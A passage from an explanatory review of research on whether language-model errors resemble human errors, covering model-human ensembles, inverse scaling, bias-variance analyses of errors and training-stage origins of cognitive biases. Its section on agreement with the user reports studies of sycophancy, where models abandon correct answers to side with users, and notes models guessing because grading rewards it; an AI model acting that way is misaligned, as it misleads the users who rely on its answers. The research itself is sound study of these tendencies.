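A third possibility is that better models fail only on hard questions, which may have especially tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause of the similarity, but they call this analysis preliminary.

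The design of a test can also create shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letters rather than following the content. After correcting for this preference, Ali found only a marginal pattern, which seemed to come from the same small model and two pairs of near-identical models.

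### Combining people and models

If people and models fail on different cases, combining their answers should be able to beat either alone. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this with 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

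A program matched the answers to standard medical terms, so different names for a disease counted as the same diagnosis. It gave each diagnosis a score of 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second place and so on, and added up the weighted scores. The weights depended on how accurate each model, or physicians in general, had been on a separate set of cases. One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

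The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed, and often ranked it first. Combining the lists helped because they tended to agree on correct diagnoses and differ on wrong ones, as in the earlier calculation of majority answers. But the cases were chosen partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

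Combining a newer model's answers with people's hardly helped across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on subjects such as science, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time on its own, and 69.3% when a program chose between its answer and people's based on how confident each was. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The program couldn't identify those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

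In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more room for improvement but were no more successful at achieving it. On 3,957 questions, the majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The methods they tested were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

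These failures don't show that people and models make the same errors, because a combination also needs a way to tell who is right. How often people are right where the model is wrong is a more direct test. If their errors were unrelated, people would do as well on those cases as they do overall:

| | People right on all cases | People right where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zöller and colleagues (individual physicians) | 51% | 30–38% |
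| Xu and colleagues (majority answer) | 50% | about 29% |
| Shi and colleagues (majority answer) | 63% | 37% |

In all three studies, people did much worse on the cases that the model got wrong, so some cases were hard for both. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in ten sets of decisions, ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When one person disagreed with an AI system and was right, a second person who hadn't seen the system's answer sided with the system 53% of the time. Even so, having a second person settle disagreements was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting people decide after seeing the system's advice.

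People still corrected about a third of the models' errors, but this alone doesn't show that those errors differ in kind from human ones. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would correct half of them. Guessing can't explain the medical result, because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, but physicians also correct one another. A single physician missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, while the combined list of five physicians missed it in 22%.

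Better evidence of a difference is that, in two studies, models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled people's. Shi and colleagues compared which questions each got wrong, and found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini but only 0.41 between a model and people. Zöller and colleagues also compared the wrong answers themselves, and found that two models were more likely to share a wrong first diagnosis than a model and a physician were. With so many possible diagnoses, such matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

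Neither comparison included pairs of people. If physicians' wrong diagnoses vary widely, a model would rarely match any particular physician, even if it made a mistake that physicians commonly make. People's errors are also correlated. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, people without AI help were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 75.6% of the time.

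*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting real events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and the correlation depends partly on the questions. For example, when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would require giving the same questions to many people and many models, then checking whether the wrong answers that models share are also common among people.

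## Scaling experiments on which errors shrink

Models from different companies differ in data, design and post-training as well as size. Researchers therefore isolate the effect of scaling by comparing models from one family, or by running a single model with more or less computing power.

### A smooth average and uneven errors

The power law given earlier relates the loss to model size alone. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula that also includes data:

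L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. They estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21% and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%. Computing power affects the loss through both terms, because training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations.

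The formula describes the average loss over tokens, which can fall smoothly while the losses on individual tokens change unevenly. If the average falls from 2.0 to 1.9, every token may have improved by 0.1, or one token in a hundred may have improved by 10 while the rest stayed the same. Some tokens could also have become harder to predict. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a power law by adding the remaining loss from patterns a model has learned to the loss from patterns it has not. The number of learned patterns increases with the amount of data.

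A change in loss also doesn't translate directly into a change in answers. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a model always picks the likelier one. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the loss on that question falls by 0.2 and the model goes from always wrong to always right. If the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the loss falls by 0.1 and no answer changes.

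### Tasks on which larger models did worse

McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, reported on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They chose eleven tasks and proposed four causes:

- Larger models may repeat a memorized phrase instead of following instructions. Asked for a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", they tend to write "fonder".
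- They may imitate faulty reasoning in their training text.
- They may answer an easier question contained in the real one, for example by ignoring a "not".
- They may learn the wrong lesson from examples in the prompt. In one task, every example of a good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. Larger models then judged new bets by their outcome instead of their odds.

People also judge decisions by their outcomes, but in this case the choice of examples encouraged the error.

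Most of these trends didn't last. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested models trained with up to five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four of the eleven tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved steadily on one. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 got every question about bets right. A trend over one range of model sizes is therefore weak evidence about how larger models will perform.

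In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models with more post-training were right more often, but they also avoided far fewer questions. Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while a newer one gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. The newer model is right twice as often, but it also gives 15 more wrong answers.

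The larger models improved most on hard questions but still failed on some easy ones. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which a user could trust the models' answers without checking them. People who did check the answers also accepted many wrong ones.

The most advanced model in that study was GPT-4, and later models show that developers can reverse the decline in avoidance. In 2025, OpenAI compared two reasoning models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Errors fell by almost two-thirds, while accuracy hardly changed. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess because training and grading reward guessing.

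### Systematic and random error as models scale

Hägele and colleagues asked whether the errors that remain in more capable models are systematic or random. They used the split described earlier (error = bias² + variance) and divided the total variance by the total error across each set of questions, which gives a share that can rise even when both bias and variance fall.

The experiments used Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all with reasoning. The tasks included graduate-level science questions from GPQA, the multiple-choice test MMLU, real programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For GPQA, which is also multiple-choice, and MMLU, the researchers collected 30 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples with three attempts each. The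 variance therefore includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance.

| What changed | Models | Effect on the variance share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions | All | Rose |
| Larger model, easy questions | Qwen3 | Fell |
| Larger model, hardest questions | Qwen3 | Stayed flat or rose, with much noise |
| Larger reasoning budget | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
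| Averaging several answers | o4-mini | Fell sharply |

Questions that need longer reasoning also tend to be harder. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at each question into a half with shorter reasoning and a half with longer reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were considerably more random in the longer half.

The comparison by size grouped questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. As model size increased, accuracy improved in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. Squared bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 showed broadly similar patterns, although on MMLU variance's share of Llama 3's error didn't rise on the hardest questions.

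Averaging several answers reduces variance because independent random errors partly cancel. If a question has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, averaging ten answers leaves the squared bias at 0.04 but cuts the variance to 0.006, so variance falls from 60% of the total error to 13%. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers. They point out that an agent often can't use this method, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

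### When an attempt either succeeds or fails

Part of the result about size may follow from arithmetic. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and that success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Its average result is p, which falls short of the target by 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance of the results is p(1 − p). Together they give

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

This is the error rate, and dividing the variance by it gives a variance share of exactly p:

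| Success rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that never solves a task makes only systematic errors by this measure. Once it sometimes solves the task, its errors must look more random, even if it otherwise fails in the same way. For a set of tasks, the variance share is the chance that a second attempt would succeed after a randomly chosen failure. A rising share can therefore be good for someone who can check the result and try again.

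The programming measure fits this case exactly because Hägele and colleagues scored each attempt by which automatic tests the code passed. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why longer attempts were more random. Longer attempts generally passed fewer tests. If every test had the same chance of passing, a lower pass rate would mean a lower variance share, but the share rose. Failures on the short tasks must have come mostly from tests that the models nearly always failed, while more of the failures on long tasks came from tests that they sometimes passed.

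Multiple-choice questions are more complicated because the measure uses probabilities over the options. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini had to state a probability for each option. If a model gives the right option a 30% probability every time, its responses don't vary, so all its error is systematic. A model can therefore go from no confidence in the right answer to some confidence without looking more random.

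However, the result about size comes mainly from Qwen3, and Hägele and colleagues don't describe asking it for probabilities. If its answers were single letters, the squared-error version of their measure gives this variance share for one question:

½ [1 + p − (1 − p)C]

C is the chance that two wrong answers to the question are the same. If all the wrong answers are the same, C is 1 and the share is again p. If some differ, the share is higher. A model that goes from never to sometimes choosing the right letter can therefore still look more random because of the arithmetic alone. The logarithmic version behind their main results changes more abruptly. With single-letter answers, it counts nearly all the error on a question as random once the right answer becomes the model's most common answer.

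Arithmetic could therefore explain much of the rise on the hardest questions, where larger models improved most, but not the fall on easy questions, where success rates also rose. A fall can happen only if the remaining errors are concentrated in questions the model gets wrong nearly every time.

### Criticism of the hot mess result

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objected that the results on model size were mixed and leaned against the idea that larger models are more random. For Gemma 3, for example, the variance share fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also pointed out that a model with tiny errors could have a very high variance share, and that a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

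Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the relationship with size was complex, but that greater capability didn't consistently make errors less random. He considered the relationship with task length extremely robust. He also noted that the variance share clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings.

Those two settings are weak evidence about large language models. In one, only eleven people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence or coherence. In the other, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Squared bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, but the largest had only about five million parameters. The mixed results came from the third setting, which used Qwen3.

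After the criticism, the researchers renamed the variance share from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". The original term can also suggest that a system has no stable goals or can't carry out a long plan. Their revised summary describes the relationship between error-incoherence and model size as inconsistent.

A separate post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the result that longer reasoning goes with more random errors. A short chain of reasoning may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The correlation would remain, so a user would still have reason to expect less repeatable errors after unusually long reasoning, but making a model reason for longer wouldn't necessarily make its errors more random.

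### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that random errors become less common as models get larger, while repeated errors persist. They used short trivia questions from TriviaQA and short science questions from SciQ to test Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. For each wrong answer, they compared the model's most likely response with 15 randomly sampled ones. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

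Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. This appears to conflict with the claim that larger models' errors are often more random. The table uses 100 invented easy questions and 100 invented hard ones to show how both patterns could occur. Each model always answers the remaining questions correctly.

| | Always wrong | Right half the time | Expected errors | Variance share |
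|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, smaller model | 5 | 20 | 15 | 33% |
| Easy questions, larger model | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8% |
| Hard questions, smaller model | 80 | 20 | 90 | 6% |
| Hard questions, larger model | 40 | 60 | 70 | 21% |

On the easy questions, the larger model has mostly eliminated its occasional mistakes and is left with those it always makes. On the hard ones, it has begun to solve problems that the smaller model never solved. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, which are probably like the easy ones. Hägele and colleagues also found that the variance share fell with size on easy MMLU questions. Their flat or rising shares came from questions that required the longest reasoning.

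The models also differed. Tan and colleagues used models without extended reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues used reasoning models for their main comparison of model sizes. Neither group applied both measures to the same questions, so this explanation remains untested.

The strict definition of a self-consistent error could also hide changes. If a model gives its usual wrong answer 90% of the time, 15 random responses will all match it in only 21% of cases, compared with 86% if it gives that answer 99% of the time. So the count of self-consistent errors could stay level because larger models correct some of them while becoming more certain of other mistakes. Tan and colleagues also excluded refusals and sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the most common answer more dominant. Wrong answer keys may also keep the count from falling.

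Repeated errors are particularly hard to detect. One common method asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among its answers as a warning. Tan and colleagues measured how often such a method would rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would score 50%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SciQ, the method scored 88% on inconsistent errors but 46% on self-consistent ones. So a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder for users to notice.

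It isn't clear how many of these errors are human-like. Tan and colleagues suggest supervised training and common misconceptions in the training data as possible causes. If misconceptions were the main cause, different models should often make the same mistake. But Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This low overlap doesn't rule out misconceptions, because the larger model may have corrected many of them.

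Some repeated errors depend on the layout of the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined answers to GPQA questions that different people had collected from the same models. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in 28% of the cases for everyone who ran them, so chance alone didn't produce these errors. But when the researchers shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same for only 56% of the questions, and that of GPT-4.1-mini's for only 35%. A model's preference for an option's position can produce systematic errors that don't come from a human misconception.

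### Mistakes within a long answer

Short questions can't show whether one mistake leads to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models write long factual answers, checked each claim, and estimated the rate of unsupported claims at the start and end of a response. He reported that this rate rose more steeply within the responses of larger models. His estimates for Qwen3 on one set of prompts imply the following:

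| Parameters (billions) | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 8 | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 32 | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

Over a long answer, the rate of unsupported claims rose proportionally much more for larger models, but partly because they started from a lower rate. A rate that starts at 63% can't triple. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the rise in percentage points shows no steady trend, and the largest model had the lowest rate at both the start and the end. These figures show that a good start is an unreliable guide to the rest of a long answer, but they don't support the claim that bigger models are less reliable overall.

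Mistakes also tended to follow one another. In responses with both supported and unsupported claims, the smallest Qwen3 model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model, which implies a fall from about 80% to 50% after an unsupported one. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes in both situations, but improved less after a mistake.

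Chakrabarti also divided error into squared bias and variance, but defined them differently. He compared the probabilities that smaller Qwen3 models gave to possible next tokens with those of the 32-billion-parameter model. Both parts of the disagreement shrank as models grew, but variance rose from 31% to 49% of the total between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. This variance is the spread of the disagreement across possible tokens at one point in the text, so it doesn't show whether a model would repeat an error if asked again. The comparison also treats the 32-billion-parameter model as correct, although it makes mistakes too.

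### Data, computing power and architecture

Lin and colleagues found that larger models repeated more human falsehoods, but improving prediction with more data can have a different effect. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both took about the same computing power to train. Chinchilla predicted text better and repeated fewer falsehoods, scoring 43.6% on TruthfulQA without examples, compared with 29.5% for Gopher.

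The pattern of errors in the data also matters. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained very small models on text in which half the answers were wrong. When all the wrong answers followed one rule, the models gave the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one in only 47% of pairs. When the errors followed ten different rules, the figure rose to 90%. The total probability of the right answers didn't rise, but each wrong answer became less probable because the wrong answers' share was split among more alternatives. This matches the earlier argument that choosing the most common answer removes scattered errors but preserves shared ones.

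The effect of extra computation during an answer is easier to isolate, because researchers can switch reasoning on or off in the same model. Althoubi (2026) did this with two Qwen3 models on five tests in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collecting eight answers to each question. With reasoning, the share of questions that a model got wrong more often than right fell from 37% to 14% on average, but the wrong answers were more alike in all ten comparisons. On one mathematics test, for example, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it.

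With reasoning, the model solved many of the problems, so the wrong answers in the two settings came from different sets of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both settings. The wrong answers were still more alike with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Reasoning thus reduced the number of errors but made a repeated answer a less reliable sign of correctness.

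This result is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors were more random in longer attempts. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning within the same setting. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately increased the reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for most models. Althoubi also cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

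Althoubi's figures suggest that model size has a different effect from reasoning. In eight of the ten comparisons between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, the larger model's wrong answers matched each other less often. But most of the differences were small, and the two models failed on different problems.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate and answered more consistently when a question was reworded. Switching on reasoning improved both further, but considerable inconsistency remained.

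Several of these findings rely on Qwen3, whose models differ in training as well as size. According to its technical report, Alibaba trained the smaller models partly on the outputs of larger ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model had more extensive reinforcement learning. Some apparent effects of size could therefore come from post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) supports this possibility. It found that errors made with near certainty were much more common in post-trained models than in base models, and that 68.4% of those in post-trained models recurred as the same invented answer in ten further attempts.

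There is less evidence about architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers, but did worse on later tokens, where a model has to use more preceding text. Architecture can therefore affect where prediction errors occur as well as their average size. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only loss, so their comparison doesn't show whether changing the architecture makes wrong answers more or less human-like.

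## Experiments on where biases enter in training

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in training text, size and post-training at once. If it shows more of some bias, comparing the two models doesn't reveal which change caused it. This is why Bini and colleagues couldn't tell whether human ratings had made models' preferences more human-like.

An experiment can change one part of training and keep the rest the same. For example, researchers can fine-tune copies of one base model on different sets of examples and compare the results. They need several copies per set, because chance also affects training, partly through the order of the examples. They also need a public base model and public training data, so most of the evidence comes from small open models rather than leading products.

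### Base models and instruction data

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions. One test measured the certainty effect. People tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, but a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. The second question multiplies both probabilities by four, so switching violates expected utility theory. A model's bias score is the share of its answers that choose the $3,000 in the second question minus the share that choose it in the first.

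The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, while two tuned versions scored 0.24 and 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Scores also rose for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

But a base model can score near zero without choosing rationally, because the content of a question can't mislead a model that ignores it. On another set of questions, the base version of GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Across the GPT-3 versions, belief bias rose along with accuracy at judging arguments. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't separate the causes, since the tuned models had learned from different data, some of which was secret.

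Two years later, the same group ran an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, reported in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in the resulting twelve models.

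The random seed used in fine-tuning affected the biases somewhat. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. A single fine-tuned model therefore gives a poor estimate of the size of a bias.

The researchers then tested whether the models' patterns of bias grouped better by base model or by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. The base model therefore mattered more, although even the groups with the same base model overlapped a lot. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

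The scores of the original models, before any exchange of data, help to reconcile the two studies. Positive scores are in the human direction and negative scores in the opposite one:

| | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

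Fine-tuning made all of these effects larger, which fits the 2023 study. But in the first two rows, fine-tuning moved OLMo and T5 in opposite directions, and most of the fine-tuned copies kept their base model's direction after the data swap. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a bias whose direction depends on the base model.

The experiment doesn't show that human mistakes in the training text caused the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as text, and the experiment groups all such differences under pretraining. After pretraining, it varied only the instruction data, so it doesn't measure the effects of human ratings or checked rewards.

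In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through those later stages. They measured how often it repeats one answer when many would do, such as naming the monarch every time someone asks for a random popular butterfly. This measure shows when in training a model's answers become fixed, though such repetition isn't a classic cognitive bias. They called a repeated answer deep if the model still gave it when they put the same question into everyday scenarios, and shallow if it did not.

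| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences and checked rewards | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep repetition was already in the base model, while the shallow kind grew at every later stage. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports a related change in models that judge human perspectives. Post-trained models had more systematic error and much less variance than their base versions, though the paper calls this "soft evidence". Post-training may thus make some mistakes more repeatable even when it doesn't introduce them.

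*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and traced their geopolitical bias mainly to post-training rather than pretraining.

### Agreement with the user

If a user says "I think the answer is B", a model may give up a correct answer and choose B. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy, and often attribute it to human ratings. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) summarise the usual explanation in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. Raters can prefer answers that agree with them. A reward model, which developers train to predict ratings, can learn this preference, and training with that reward model can then make the model more sycophantic.

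On this explanation, a model agrees with users who are wrong because it predicts their approval well. Suppose that users approve of 80% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of the correct answers that contradict them. A user who is wrong is then more likely to approve of a wrong answer that agrees with them than of a correct one. A more accurate reward model would learn these rates more exactly, so it would still score the wrong answer higher.

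The mistake a model makes also depends on who is asking. If a user suggests a wrong answer that hardly anyone else would give and the model agrees, its error isn't human-like in the sense used here, even though people also give in to suggestions.

Direct evidence about ratings is limited. In the 2023 study by Itzhak and colleagues, the GPT-3 version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 0.67 on the certainty effect and the version trained without it scored 0.24, but OpenAI may have changed other things too. A reward model can also have preferences that don't come from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency (achieving things), while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion (relating to others). More rating data reduced the difference.

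Two studies with the same first author disagree about whether models' tendency to agree with users comes from post-training at all. Both used multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a user's suggestion or an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that four of five base models almost never gave up a correct answer when a cue was added. The Llama base model did so 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for its post-trained version. They concluded that post-training largely shapes the tendency to follow cues.

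The October study, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a problem with comparing base and post-trained models on questions formatted as a chat. Most base models rarely answer these questions correctly, so there are few correct answers for a cue to change. When questions were in plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, base models often followed cues. Post-training significantly reduced this in four of six models and may have increased it in one.

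The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, this model followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect. Models can therefore follow cues without having been rewarded for agreement. The base model already had this ability, and learning the chat format was enough to bring it out.

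In 12 of 13 tests, cues raised the probability of the wrong answer more after the final stage of reinforcement learning than before it. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose parameters hardly changed during that stage. The final stage used verifiable rewards, so human approval can't directly explain the increase.

To find the cause, the researchers swapped attention patterns, which determine how much each part of a text influences the others, between models from before and after that training stage. Swapping them in six middle layers moved the effect of a user's suggestion 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level. The change in behaviour therefore came largely from changes in the attention patterns.

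The outcome still depended on the training recipe. Meta's post-trained version of the same Llama base was less susceptible than the open Tulu project's version. The attention heads behind these effects played only a modest role in agreement on free-form answers, so the results may not apply to ordinary conversation.

### Training to reason

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. They fitted each set of answers with a formula that includes a measure of decisiveness, where values near zero mean almost random choices. They capped it at 1,000. For three pairs of open models, one conversational and one trained for reasoning, they found these values when the prompt stated the probabilities:

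| | Gains: conversational | Gains: reasoning | Losses: conversational | Losses: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 726 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 1,000 | 121 | 1,000 |

People scored 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses. The conversational Qwen models, unlike the reasoning versions, therefore shared the human pattern of near-random choices about losses. The Olmo pair gives the cleanest comparison because both versions share a base model. The Olmo reasoning version also came closer to choosing the option with the highest average payoff, though its answers correlated slightly more with people's than the conversational version's did.

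Consistency is a better test of rationality than whether a model chooses the highest average payoff, because other policies can also be rational. Among the leading models in the study, reasoning models hardly changed their choices when the researchers reordered the options or described gains as losses. Conversational models changed theirs a lot, and reacted more strongly to framing than people did.

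The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact values. The advantage of the open reasoning models also shrank when the models were given a history of results instead of stated probabilities. Ge and colleagues found no consistent effect of preference training or checked rewards across the Olmo stages. They suggest the difference comes mainly from the worked examples in supervised fine-tuning.

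*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases in 30 management scenarios and found that reasoning made no clear difference. Its comparisons included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each with reasoning on and off. These comparisons test the effect of using reasoning within a model, not of training it to reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, susceptibility to irrelevant details across four model families was 0.031 higher with reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No model became reliably less biased as it used more reasoning tokens.

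However, the amount of reasoning was small. Claude averaged about 620 tokens at the highest setting and GPT-5.1 about 118. Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. Four of the other five leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with five scenarios per bias, only the reversal for framing was reliable.

These studies may disagree because they used different tasks. A model that has learned to calculate can work out average payoffs and use them to check its first impression, but a management scenario offers no such calculation. A supposedly irrelevant detail may also be informative, as a doctor's choice of wording can be. One example is the number in a question about whether a manager will allocate more than 74% of a budget.

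### Correction by prompt and by steering

Developers could also try to correct biases after training. When Bini and colleagues told models to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility, rational answers increased by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help on the three questions where they tested it. Giving models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings reduced rational answers by about 29%, even though the researchers also told the models to avoid the mistakes it described.

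A simpler instruction did better on anchoring. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, though with so few scenarios the result could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Corrections may also work less well on tendencies that come from pretraining. When Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give more varied answers, shallow repetition fell by 10.3 percentage points and deep repetition by 4.5 points.

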